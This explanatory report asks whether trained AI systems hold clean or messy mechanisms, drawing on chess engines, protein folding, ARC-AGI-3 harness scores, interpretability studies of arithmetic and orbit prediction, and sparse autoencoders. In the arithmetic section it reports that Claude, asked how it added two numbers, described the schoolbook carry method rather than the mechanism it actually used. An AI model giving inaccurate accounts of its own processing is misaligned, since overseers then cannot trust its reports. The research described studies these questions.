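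The network made Stockfish slower but stronger. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put the new engine's speed at more than 50 million positions a second, about half the old rate. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a gain of 130 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring 68% of the points against the previous version. The Stockfish 12 announcement attributed the gain to the network and the accompanying tuning of the rest of the engine.

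Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, which means the engine with the network should take 81% of the points. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the old evaluation, was up to 27 Elo stronger than its predecessor. The network had also changed, so the deletion may have contributed nothing to that gain, but it evidently did no serious harm.

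This is a fairly clean measurement of a performance gap, since developers had spent decades on the hand-written part. It probably overstates the gap somewhat, because they stopped improving that part once the network replaced it, and tuned everything else to suit the network. The result also answers part of Loosemore's argument about search. Developers couldn't say what their designed system was missing, but training found a better substitute. They needed only a score that rewarded each slightly better guess about a position. People had failed to write down everything useful about a chess position, though someone might still manage it by studying what the network learned.

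Stockfish evaluates positions with a trained network, but its search is still largely designed by people, who proposed many refinements and tested them over thousands of games. Stockfish 16 won the major engine tournaments of its time. Its opponent in most finals was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, which relies more heavily on its network and learned mostly from games against itself. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela's team supplied billions of positions to train the network in Stockfish 14.

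### Protein structure

The history of protein prediction gives more support to design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Marr considered folding the best candidate for a problem with no short theory. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind test on newly determined structures. Its predicted backbones were typically off by 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

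*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with many parts designed specifically for predicting protein structure. It first aligns the protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, because two positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates the entries in groups of three, because any two sides of a triangle limit the third. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. Another module places the amino acids in space and is built so that the protein's overall orientation doesn't matter.

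People can state the purpose of each part of AlphaFold 2, but training set the weights inside it, and the designers don't know in detail how each part does its job. AlphaFold 2 therefore isn't a cleaned-up design. Its success shows how much design can help a trained system, but not whether people can do without training.

Jumper and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold with various components removed and found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. Some of these overlap. For example, AlphaFold has two kinds of triangle update, and a network with either one still produces accurate structures, though having both is better. The clearest numbers are for two of the databases AlphaFold searches for related sequences. Removing one lowered the average score by 0.4 points out of 100, removing the other lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. The interaction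 measure from the earlier discussion of ablation is −5.0, so each database mostly compensates for the loss of the other. The changes were also uneven, with most proteins' scores hardly changing and a few falling by more than 20 points.

Other parts added little or no accuracy. The competition version combined several runs with different random choices, and the team later found that a single run was about as accurate and eight times faster. The last stage, which adjusts the structure according to physical forces, removes impossible bond shapes but doesn't improve overall accuracy.

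Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked in *SimpleFold* how much of this machinery was necessary. Their network, built at Apple, uses ordinary transformer blocks, with no aligned sequences, pair table or triangle updates. It learns about rotation from proteins turned at random during training, and it gets information about the sequence from ESM2, a language model trained on proteins. ESMFold, an older system, is a useful comparison because it also uses a protein language model instead of alignments but keeps the pair table and triangle updates. The scores below measure how well the predicted overall shape matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. CAMEO22 is the easier set of proteins, and computation is in billions of operations per pass through the network.

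| System | Aligned relatives | Pair table and triangles | CAMEO22 | CASP14 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 | 30,935 |
| ESMFold | no | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 | 3,400 |
| SimpleFold, 0.7 billion weights | no | no | 0.829 | 0.680 | 310 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 | 1,382 |

The largest SimpleFold model reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on CAMEO22 and 85% on CASP14, the harder set. On CASP14 it falls short of a perfect score by 0.280, 81% more than AlphaFold 2's 0.155. Wang and colleagues call SimpleFold "competitive", which is fair for CAMEO22 but generous for CASP14.

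The comparison with ESMFold suggests why AlphaFold leads on CASP14. ESMFold uses the triangle operations but not the aligned sequences of related proteins, and it does slightly worse there than the largest SimpleFold. So AlphaFold's lead probably comes more from the evolutionary information than from the triangle operations. Those operations still seem to help smaller networks. ESMFold beats the SimpleFold of about the same size on both test sets, and SimpleFold overtakes it only on CASP14, with more than twice as many weights.

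AlphaFold loses its main advantage when a protein has no known related sequences to align. On 62 proteins designed from scratch, SimpleFold scored 0.852 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.831.

SimpleFold may have inherited some of AlphaFold's design through its training data. Only about 160,000 of its roughly 9 million training structures came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had predicted the rest, so their specialised parts shaped what SimpleFold learned. Wang and colleagues checked this by training the smaller version on experimental structures alone, which gave 0.606 on CASP14. They then used it to predict structures for more proteins and trained a new network on those predictions. After two rounds the score reached 0.649, compared with 0.680 for the version trained on the other systems' predictions. The general design can evidently achieve most of that performance without those predictions.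 But the test wasn't completely free of the older systems' influence, because the extra proteins came from collections already filtered by how confident those systems were.

SimpleFold also includes some hand-designed parts. It groups atoms by amino acid, and part of its loss penalizes wrong distances between nearby atoms. When the researchers dropped that term in the last phase of training, the score for local detail fell from 0.767 to 0.711, while the score for overall shape stayed at 0.831. A benchmark that measured only overall shape would have missed the term's benefit.

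In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, SimpleFold usually got the local structures right but misplaced them relative to one another. ESMFold made the same kind of mistake on some of the same proteins, so the researchers suspect the language model that both systems use. A simplified system's failures can therefore give a good hint about what to improve, contrary to what Loosemore expected of simplified minds.

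### The bitter lesson

Sutton draws a general rule from histories like these. Building in what researchers know about a problem helps at first but later holds them back, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use more computation. His chess example was Deep Blue, whose deep search disappointed researchers who had wanted to win with a better understanding of the game.

The replacement of Stockfish's evaluation fits Sutton's rule well. Stockfish still relies on search, which Sutton counts as a general method, although many of the refinements to that search depend on knowledge of chess. In protein prediction, only the first half of the pattern has clearly happened. Jumper and colleagues say that building in geometry and physics let AlphaFold learn far more efficiently from limited data, and the general design hasn't caught up on CASP14. Sutton could answer that it will. His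 rule is hard to refute because it has no time limit, so a hybrid that leads today can always count as a temporary exception.

Scientific American reports that many researchers think the essay overstates its case. They point out that successful trained systems still contain a lot of design, sometimes in places that are easy to overlook. For instance, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solves olympiad problems with a network that learned from problems written in a symbolic language, and people designed the source of those training problems.

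The disagreement depends partly on what counts as built-in knowledge. AlphaFold's triangle updates are based on a fact about distances between any objects in space, yet Wang and colleagues treat them as specialised parts. A rule for keeping notes during a long task is also general, but people still have to write it. Sutton's rule is most useful as a warning about built-in knowledge that limits what a system can learn later. It applies much less to designed parts that help a trained model use what it has already learned.

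### One model, two scores

Researchers can use the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to test the same trained model in different harnesses, meaning the software around the model. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who solved the same levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for the model in two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter.

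The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the history when it gets long. These general features are available to any developer and involve no special knowledge of the games.

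OpenAI had already criticized the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because it threw away the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh at every move. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support it.

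The 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing models, because the conditions are the same for all of them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, a gain of almost 55 points from a better model with the software unchanged. People who think performance comes mostly from training can reasonably cite that gain.

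The 99.9% is evidence about the model and its memory software together, under conditions closer to those in which OpenAI's customers use its models. It also shows that Astra's trained network could do much more than the standard harness revealed. But the 37-point difference isn't the designed software's share of the performance. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness removes something the network has learned to rely on. As in any ablation, this can exaggerate the damage.

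ARC Prize also varied how much private reasoning Astra could do, and the results show how poorly the score divides into separate shares.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, going from no reasoning to the maximum adds 27.5 points. In the Provider Adapter it adds 1.9. The interaction measure is

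98.6 − 62.7 − 96.7 + 35.2 = −25.6

so better memory and more reasoning largely stand in for each other. Part of this may only reflect the ceiling, since no score can go above 100%. It's also odd that a little reasoning in the standard harness did worse than none. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes that survive, but ARC Prize doesn't test that explanation.

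Better software can apparently make up for a weaker model as well. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the benchmark, cleared every level. This isn't equivalent to Astra's 99.9%, because clearing a level doesn't earn full marks if it takes too many actions. Still, it's hard to give training all the credit for these results. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

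In another harness, where Astra could write and run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize counts such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Each program had a stated job, and a person could read and test it, although the network that wrote the programs was produced by training.

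## Do trained networks contain clean algorithms or collections of heuristics?

Training can find mechanisms that designers missed, but a high score doesn't show what kind of mechanism a network has learned. A network that adds correctly might contain a short general procedure, thousands of special-case rules, or something with no description shorter than its own weights. If it contains the short procedure, people could in principle write it down and build a cleaned-up version that scores just as well. Some people think this is hopeless for anything as capable as a language model, because its disorder reflects disorder in the world.

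### Is the disorder necessary?

In a 2026 online discussion, one commenter made this case by comparing language models to office software. Microsoft Windows and Office together contain roughly 400 million lines of code, and the computer scientist Alan Kay has complained that better engineers would need far fewer. The commenter used to agree with Kay, but came to think that compact programs stay compact by requiring more of their users. The typesetting program TeX produces excellent documents with much less code than Microsoft Word, but its users have to learn a strict set of rules. Word's code can't be short because it has to handle whatever users might do, such as putting a spreadsheet in the middle of a letter.

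A language model similarly has to allow for whatever people might write. On this view, its weights hold a huge collection of facts, habits and special-case rules, and only the training procedure that gathered them has a clean description. Even if the laws of nature are short, they don't offer a shortcut, because predicting anything in particular from them also requires a great deal of information about how the universe started out.

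The commenter thought it was no accident that 400 million is about the number of weights in a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. That match means very little, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and a line of code isn't equivalent to a weight. The rest of the argument is stronger, because nobody can rewrite a million unrelated facts as a short theory, so a system that needs those facts will be large.

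But a large system can still be readable. A telephone directory is long because it lists many people, but each entry is clear. A language model that was large only because the world is complicated could likewise be scruffy without being messy. Loosemore's conclusion requires messy mechanisms, and the world's complexity is no particular reason to expect them.

Someone replied to the commenter that researchers do extract clean structures from messy networks, and gave the days of the week as an example. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the seven days as points around a circle, and use the circle to work out which day comes two days after Monday. The commenter accepted that people can understand individual phenomena like this one, but said that a network as a whole might still have no organising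 principle that anyone could state in fewer than 500 million numbers.

Another reply disputed the comparison to Word, arguing that programmers could only build Word because it reuses simple components, such as parsers, which work out the structure of text. The odd details mostly matter where they occur, so a programmer can change one feature after learning the general structure and a few local facts. This is roughly what Simon meant by near-decomposability. The same person admitted that nobody can do this with an arbitrary part of a language model.

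The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* predicts that any system able to predict human writing as well as GPT-4 would be very hard to read at first, whether or not it was a neural network. If so, avoiding neural networks won't produce an equally capable system that is easier to read. The prediction is hard to test because the only systems that predict text this well are neural networks.

An interpretability researcher who read the essay agreed that an easily readable alternative was unlikely, but objected that networks are also hard to read for reasons specific to them. One reason is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept is a pattern of activity across many units and the patterns overlap. A single unit may then respond to several unrelated things. A system that stored the same knowledge differently might be easier to read.

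Another reader argued that if interpretability research succeeds, it will turn a network into a readable program, which people could have written in the first place. The essay's author replied that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, every network made from the most common kind of unit is exactly equivalent to some decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, but a method that learns decision trees directly might not find that tree in the lifetime of the Sun. The author is right, so a clean algorithm inside a trained network would show that the finished system doesn't depend on messy mechanisms, but not that designers could have built it without training.

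### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood networks do modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock, for example, it is 3 o'clock. You can work this out by adding angles. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. They add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small transformer can learn this method with no instruction in trigonometry. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%.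 This delayed success is called grokking.

The network places each number *a* on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets how far around the circle each step goes. The network has the coordinates of the two points but not their angles, so it combines them with the identities

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

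sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On the ordinary clock, 7 has coordinates (−0.87, −0.50) and 8 has (−0.50, −0.87). The identities give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, so the answer is again 3.

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With 113 numbers on the circle, two wrong answers always score 0.998, too close to 1 to separate reliably from the correct answer. So the network uses five circles with different step sizes (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

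To check this account, Nanda and colleagues approximated the network's output scores with a weighted sum of five such cosines, which accounted for 95% of the variance. Removing the five key frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Replacing the network's scores with the weighted sum lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

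In this case, a cleaned-up version performs better than the original. A formula with five fitted coefficients can replace the output of a network with more than 200,000 weights, and whatever the formula leaves out was making performance slightly worse. The improvement has no practical importance, because both versions are almost always right.

The clean mechanism depended partly on the training method. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorizes the training pairs, while the circular method develops gradually alongside. The sudden improvement comes later, when weight decay removes the memorized answers. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, here by 0.1%, so a weight that the gradient doesn't keep restoring falls to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. Without a penalty of this kind, the network didn't grok at all. The penalty on connections in Clune and colleagues'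 experiment similarly made their evolved networks tidier.

Modular addition is also a very favourable case, because people already knew a short theory of the task, the network was small, and the researchers could check every possible input. But the result extends to at least one quite different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that does modular addition with pictures of numbers. The model also turns its inputs into repeating waves and combines them with the same identities.

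### Several methods for one task

Small changes to a network can change the method it learns. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* by training transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Transformers with ordinary attention learned the clock method. In other transformers, the researchers fixed the attention so that it always weighted the two inputs in the same way, which made it harder for the network to multiply one input by the other. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but used the circles differently.

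The alternative, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza method, uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies at 225°, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies at 45°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. All pairs that add up to 3 on the clock have their midpoints on that line, and each other total has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding the right pair of slices in a pizza.

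The pizza method can't add two numbers that are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is there too, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the method is still unreliable for pairs that are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. Three circles with different step sizes were enough for 99.7%, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others.

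The network also had three extra circles that could have covered the blind spots of the main three, but they hardly affected its answers and, on their own, produced the right answer only 16.7% of the time. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles were useful early in training, until weight decay pruned most of the parts of the network that used them. The extra circles resemble the web of odd connections in this report's opening example, except that a team could leave the circles out with almost no loss in performance.

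In the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. A wrong account of the mechanism can therefore explain about three quarters of that variance. They also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method at once, and others that didn't use circles at all.

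The clock and pizza methods may be versions of a more general one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) relates both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 60 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 4 when you divide it by 3, 4 and 5, it can only be 59. The networks do something similar but approximate. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers spaced around the circle, and only the correct answer is in every group's set.

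Claims of this kind are easy to get wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the clock method to other operations, such as combining two successive reshufflings of a few objects into one. It described networks that represent each reshuffling as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the clock method combines rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on reshufflings of five and six objects and concluded, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, that the networks relied on smaller groups of reshufflings instead. Both teams had tested their explanations by intervening in the networks.

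Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing disorder where there is none. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a method harder to interpret than the one they use for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the apparent disorder came from analysing multiplication with a tool meant for addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the neurons fall into clear groups.

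Using powers turns multiplication into addition. Counting modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, and 2 plus 3 is 5, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The networks find each number's place in such a list and then use the clock method to add the places.

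Before that analysis, someone could have cited the multiplication networks as evidence that training produces mechanisms with no short description, so Marr's warning about giving up too early applies here. But the researchers knew which mathematics to try because mathematicians had long since worked out this relation between multiplication and addition. Nobody has an equivalent theory for most of what a language model does.

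### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. To find out how they do it, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) copied activity from a model working on one sum into the same model working on another, and noted which parts changed the answer. The model's arithmetic depended mostly on a small share of its neurons. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of some possible answers.

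For 47 + 36, one neuron might boost answers between 80 and 90, and another might boost answers that end in 3. Neither is enough alone, but only 83 gets a boost from both. Nikankin and colleagues called the collection a bag of heuristics because the rules have no order and nothing coordinates them. They found that the combination explains most of the accuracy of the models they studied. When they disabled the neurons behind one rule, the models lost more accuracy on sums the rule applied to than on other sums.

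We can state what each of these rules does, so the mechanism is scruffy rather than messy. But the labels don't fit perfectly. The researchers classified one neuron as responding to results between 4 and 6. The three answers it promotes most are 5, 005 and 05, which fit the label, but the next two are 948 and 891. These extra effects may be noise that other neurons cancel out, or they may matter in combination. A model rebuilt from the labels would lose them.

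Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) gave a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 with a combination of a straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a kind of helix, and nine values can describe a number's position on it, one for the line and two for each circle. When the researchers inserted a position calculated this way into a model working on a different sum, the answer moved toward the sum for the inserted number.

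Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add two numbers by combining the helices for those numbers with something like the clock method. They had good evidence that certain parts of each model take in the two helices and produce the helix for the total. They said they didn't know exactly how those parts do it, so their account doesn't explain the addition step itself.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model follows two paths at once. One estimates the total at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. If the estimate means a total from 88 to 97, 95 is the only answer that fits both results.

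Some of the parts that handle last digits were also active when Claude was completing text unrelated to school arithmetic, for example when it worked out the year of a journal volume. A part the model can reuse this way is more general than a memorized answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the carry-the-one method taught in schools. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from the mechanism it used.

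Lindsey and colleagues said their methods gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all kinds of task. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because Nanda and colleagues reported a share of the variance in output scores, and Nikankin and colleagues were explaining accuracy. It could also overstate how much the researchers understood, since they could account for only part of the computation even in the successful cases.

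### Are these different accounts of the same thing?

A bag of heuristics and a method based on trigonometry overlap a great deal. Suppose a model scores each possible answer to 36 + 59 using only two of the circles, the ones that repeat every 10 and every 100 numbers. On each circle, the score is the cosine of the angle between that answer and 95. If both circles count equally, the totals for a few candidates would be as follows.

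| Answer | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 94 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The circle of 10 gives the highest score to every number ending in 5, and the circle of 100 gives higher scores to numbers close to 95. Someone examining the neurons that take input from these circles would find one that seems to follow the rule "the answer ends in 5" and another that seems to follow "the answer is around 95". Nikankin and colleagues found rules of this kind, and Lindsey and colleagues traced these two paths through Claude. The heuristics may be how the helix appears when someone studies one neuron at a time.

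The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons together carry out a rotation or are separate rules that training added one by one. A rotation would be a single method that treats all numbers in the model's range alike, whereas separate rules could leave gaps where none applies. The helix account doesn't settle this because it doesn't explain how the model gets from two helices to one, and a large set of overlapping heuristics could perform that step.

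Neither account describes a method that works for numbers of any length, as the schoolbook method does. All three studies looked at models that answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can carry digits on the page, as a person does, and may then need these mechanisms only for simple sums.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In arithmetic, researchers can compare what they find inside a network with methods people already know. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on simulated planets moving around stars, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, according to which the force between two bodies is

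*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further, this time to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network already used something like Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The formula it found for the predicted forces had no physical meaning and changed from one sample of simulated systems to another. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when applied to predictions based on the true physical state of each system.

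They concluded that the network relied on heuristics that worked for predicting orbits, the task it had learned, but didn't carry over to the related task of predicting forces. The performance gap here unusually favors the clean theory, which would have done at least as well on orbits and much better on forces. Training didn't find that theory because predicting orbits didn't require it.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the network's own mechanism was messy. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. A network could similarly predict orbits well by fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions and using it to calculate the next one. Its method would be clean even though it didn't represent forces.

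A follow-up suggests that something like this can happen. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how the network represented positions, so that nearby points had similar values, and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force.

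You can see why the restriction matters from the equation for a planet's next position,

*x*(*t* + 1) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1) + *acceleration*

with time measured in steps. With a long history, a network can fit the whole ellipse and never needs the acceleration. With only the last two positions, it has too little of the curve to fit, so it has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force.

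So the same kind of network can learn a set of unhelpful shortcuts, Kepler's account, or something close to Newton's, depending on a few choices about its design and training. One failed network is therefore weak evidence that training can't produce clean mechanisms. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and the restriction that led to it reflects an already known fact about physics. Someone training a network on a subject whose laws haven't been discovered wouldn't know which restriction to choose.

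### Two ways to draw a skull

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared tidy and untidy networks with almost identical outputs in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. The tidy ones came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Each picture is drawn by a small network that computes the colour of each point from its coordinates. To get the untidy ones, the researchers used gradient descent to train ordinary networks to reproduce several of these pictures, including one of a skull.

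The copies were nearly perfect, but changing a single weight affected them very differently from the originals. In the Picbreeder skull, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth and changing another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the face stays intact. In the trained copy, changing a weight usually distorts several parts of the picture at once. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal organisation a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network represents one idea, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another.

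The disorganised copy only had to reproduce the picture, and it did this as well as the Picbreeder network, so you can't tell from the drawings which network is disorganised. Tidy organisation helps when someone wants a new picture, such as a skull with its mouth open, because the Picbreeder network can produce it with one small change. Kashtan and Alon's modular circuits had a similar advantage when the goal changed.

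Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it may limit how well those models generalize, come up with new ideas or continue learning. Their evidence comes from only a few small networks, each of which drew a single picture. When a network learns from one picture, nothing in its training favors separating the mouth from the rest of the skull, because the mouth never moves. Language models learn from a wide range of text in which the same ideas appear in different combinations, which may lead them to develop more reusable parts, like the ones Lindsey and colleagues found for last digits.

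Picbreeder's networks also benefited from their history. Visitors built on one another's pictures, so a picture that changed in interesting ways was more likely to have descendants, and the surviving networks descended from a long line of networks that people had found easy to modify. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted only to the finished skull. To separate the effect of this history from that of the search method, researchers would have to train a network by gradient descent on the whole series of pictures that led to the skull.

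## How much performance is lost when a model is made readable?

To measure how well a network would perform if it contained only parts that people can read, researchers need a readable version and a fair comparison with the original. Explaining one ability, such as how the network adds two numbers, isn't enough. Some researchers translate a trained network into a readable one. Others restrict a network during training to make it easier to read, and compare it with an unrestricted one. So far, both methods have produced models that perform much worse on language, though readable models often perform about as well as ordinary ones on simpler kinds of data.

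### Rewriting a network's activity

As a transformer processes a word, it keeps a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Single entries rarely have a clear meaning, because the network stores many overlapping patterns in them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and hope each one stands for something people recognise. One feature in GPT-4, for example, responds to phrases about people or things being flawed.

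Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used autoencoders of the form

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

where *x* is the original list, *z* holds the strength of every feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the offset *b* to minimise

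‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the list and its reconstruction. Earlier autoencoders kept the number of active features down by adding a penalty on their total strength, but this also weakened the features that ought to have been active.

To measure the damage, the researchers ran GPT-4 up to a layer five sixths of the way through, replaced the list with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish the job. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features. A common way to score such a replacement is

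(*L*ₐ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*ₐ − *L*₀)

where *L*₀ is the original model's loss, *L*ᵣ is the loss with the reconstruction, and *L*ₐ is the loss when someone sets the whole list to zero. The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues reported that the replacement kept 98.2% of the performance, but only in a footnote, because they thought the figure misleading. It compares the replacement with setting the list to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good. They instead estimated how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the altered GPT-4, and found it was 10% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4.

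### Why a small rise in loss is expensive

The two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls very slowly as developers add computation. Suppose that

*L* = *A* · *C*^(−0.05)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation and *A* is a constant. If a readable version has a loss of *L*′, the computation *C*′ that would give an ordinary model the same loss is

*C*′ / *C* = (*L*′ / *L*)^(−20)

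| Rise in loss | Equivalent computation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 12% | 10% |
| 25% | 1.2% |

In the made-up example from the start of this report, the original model had a loss of 2.0. A model with a loss 12% higher would still keep 97% of the original's advantage over guessing.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the exponent is a round number and the formula ignores the part of the loss that no model can avoid. When that part is included, a small rise in loss corresponds to an even larger cut in computation. Suppose that 1.7 of the 2.0 is unavoidable and that the rest falls as computation grows, with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for transformers. Cutting the computation to a tenth would then raise the avoidable part from 0.30 to 0.37, increasing the total loss by less than 4%.

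The conversion also doesn't show which abilities suffer. A model trained with a tenth of the computation would have learned less, while the altered GPT-4 still has everything its other layers learned, but one layer passes on a slightly corrupted signal. The two could have the same average loss and fail at quite different things.

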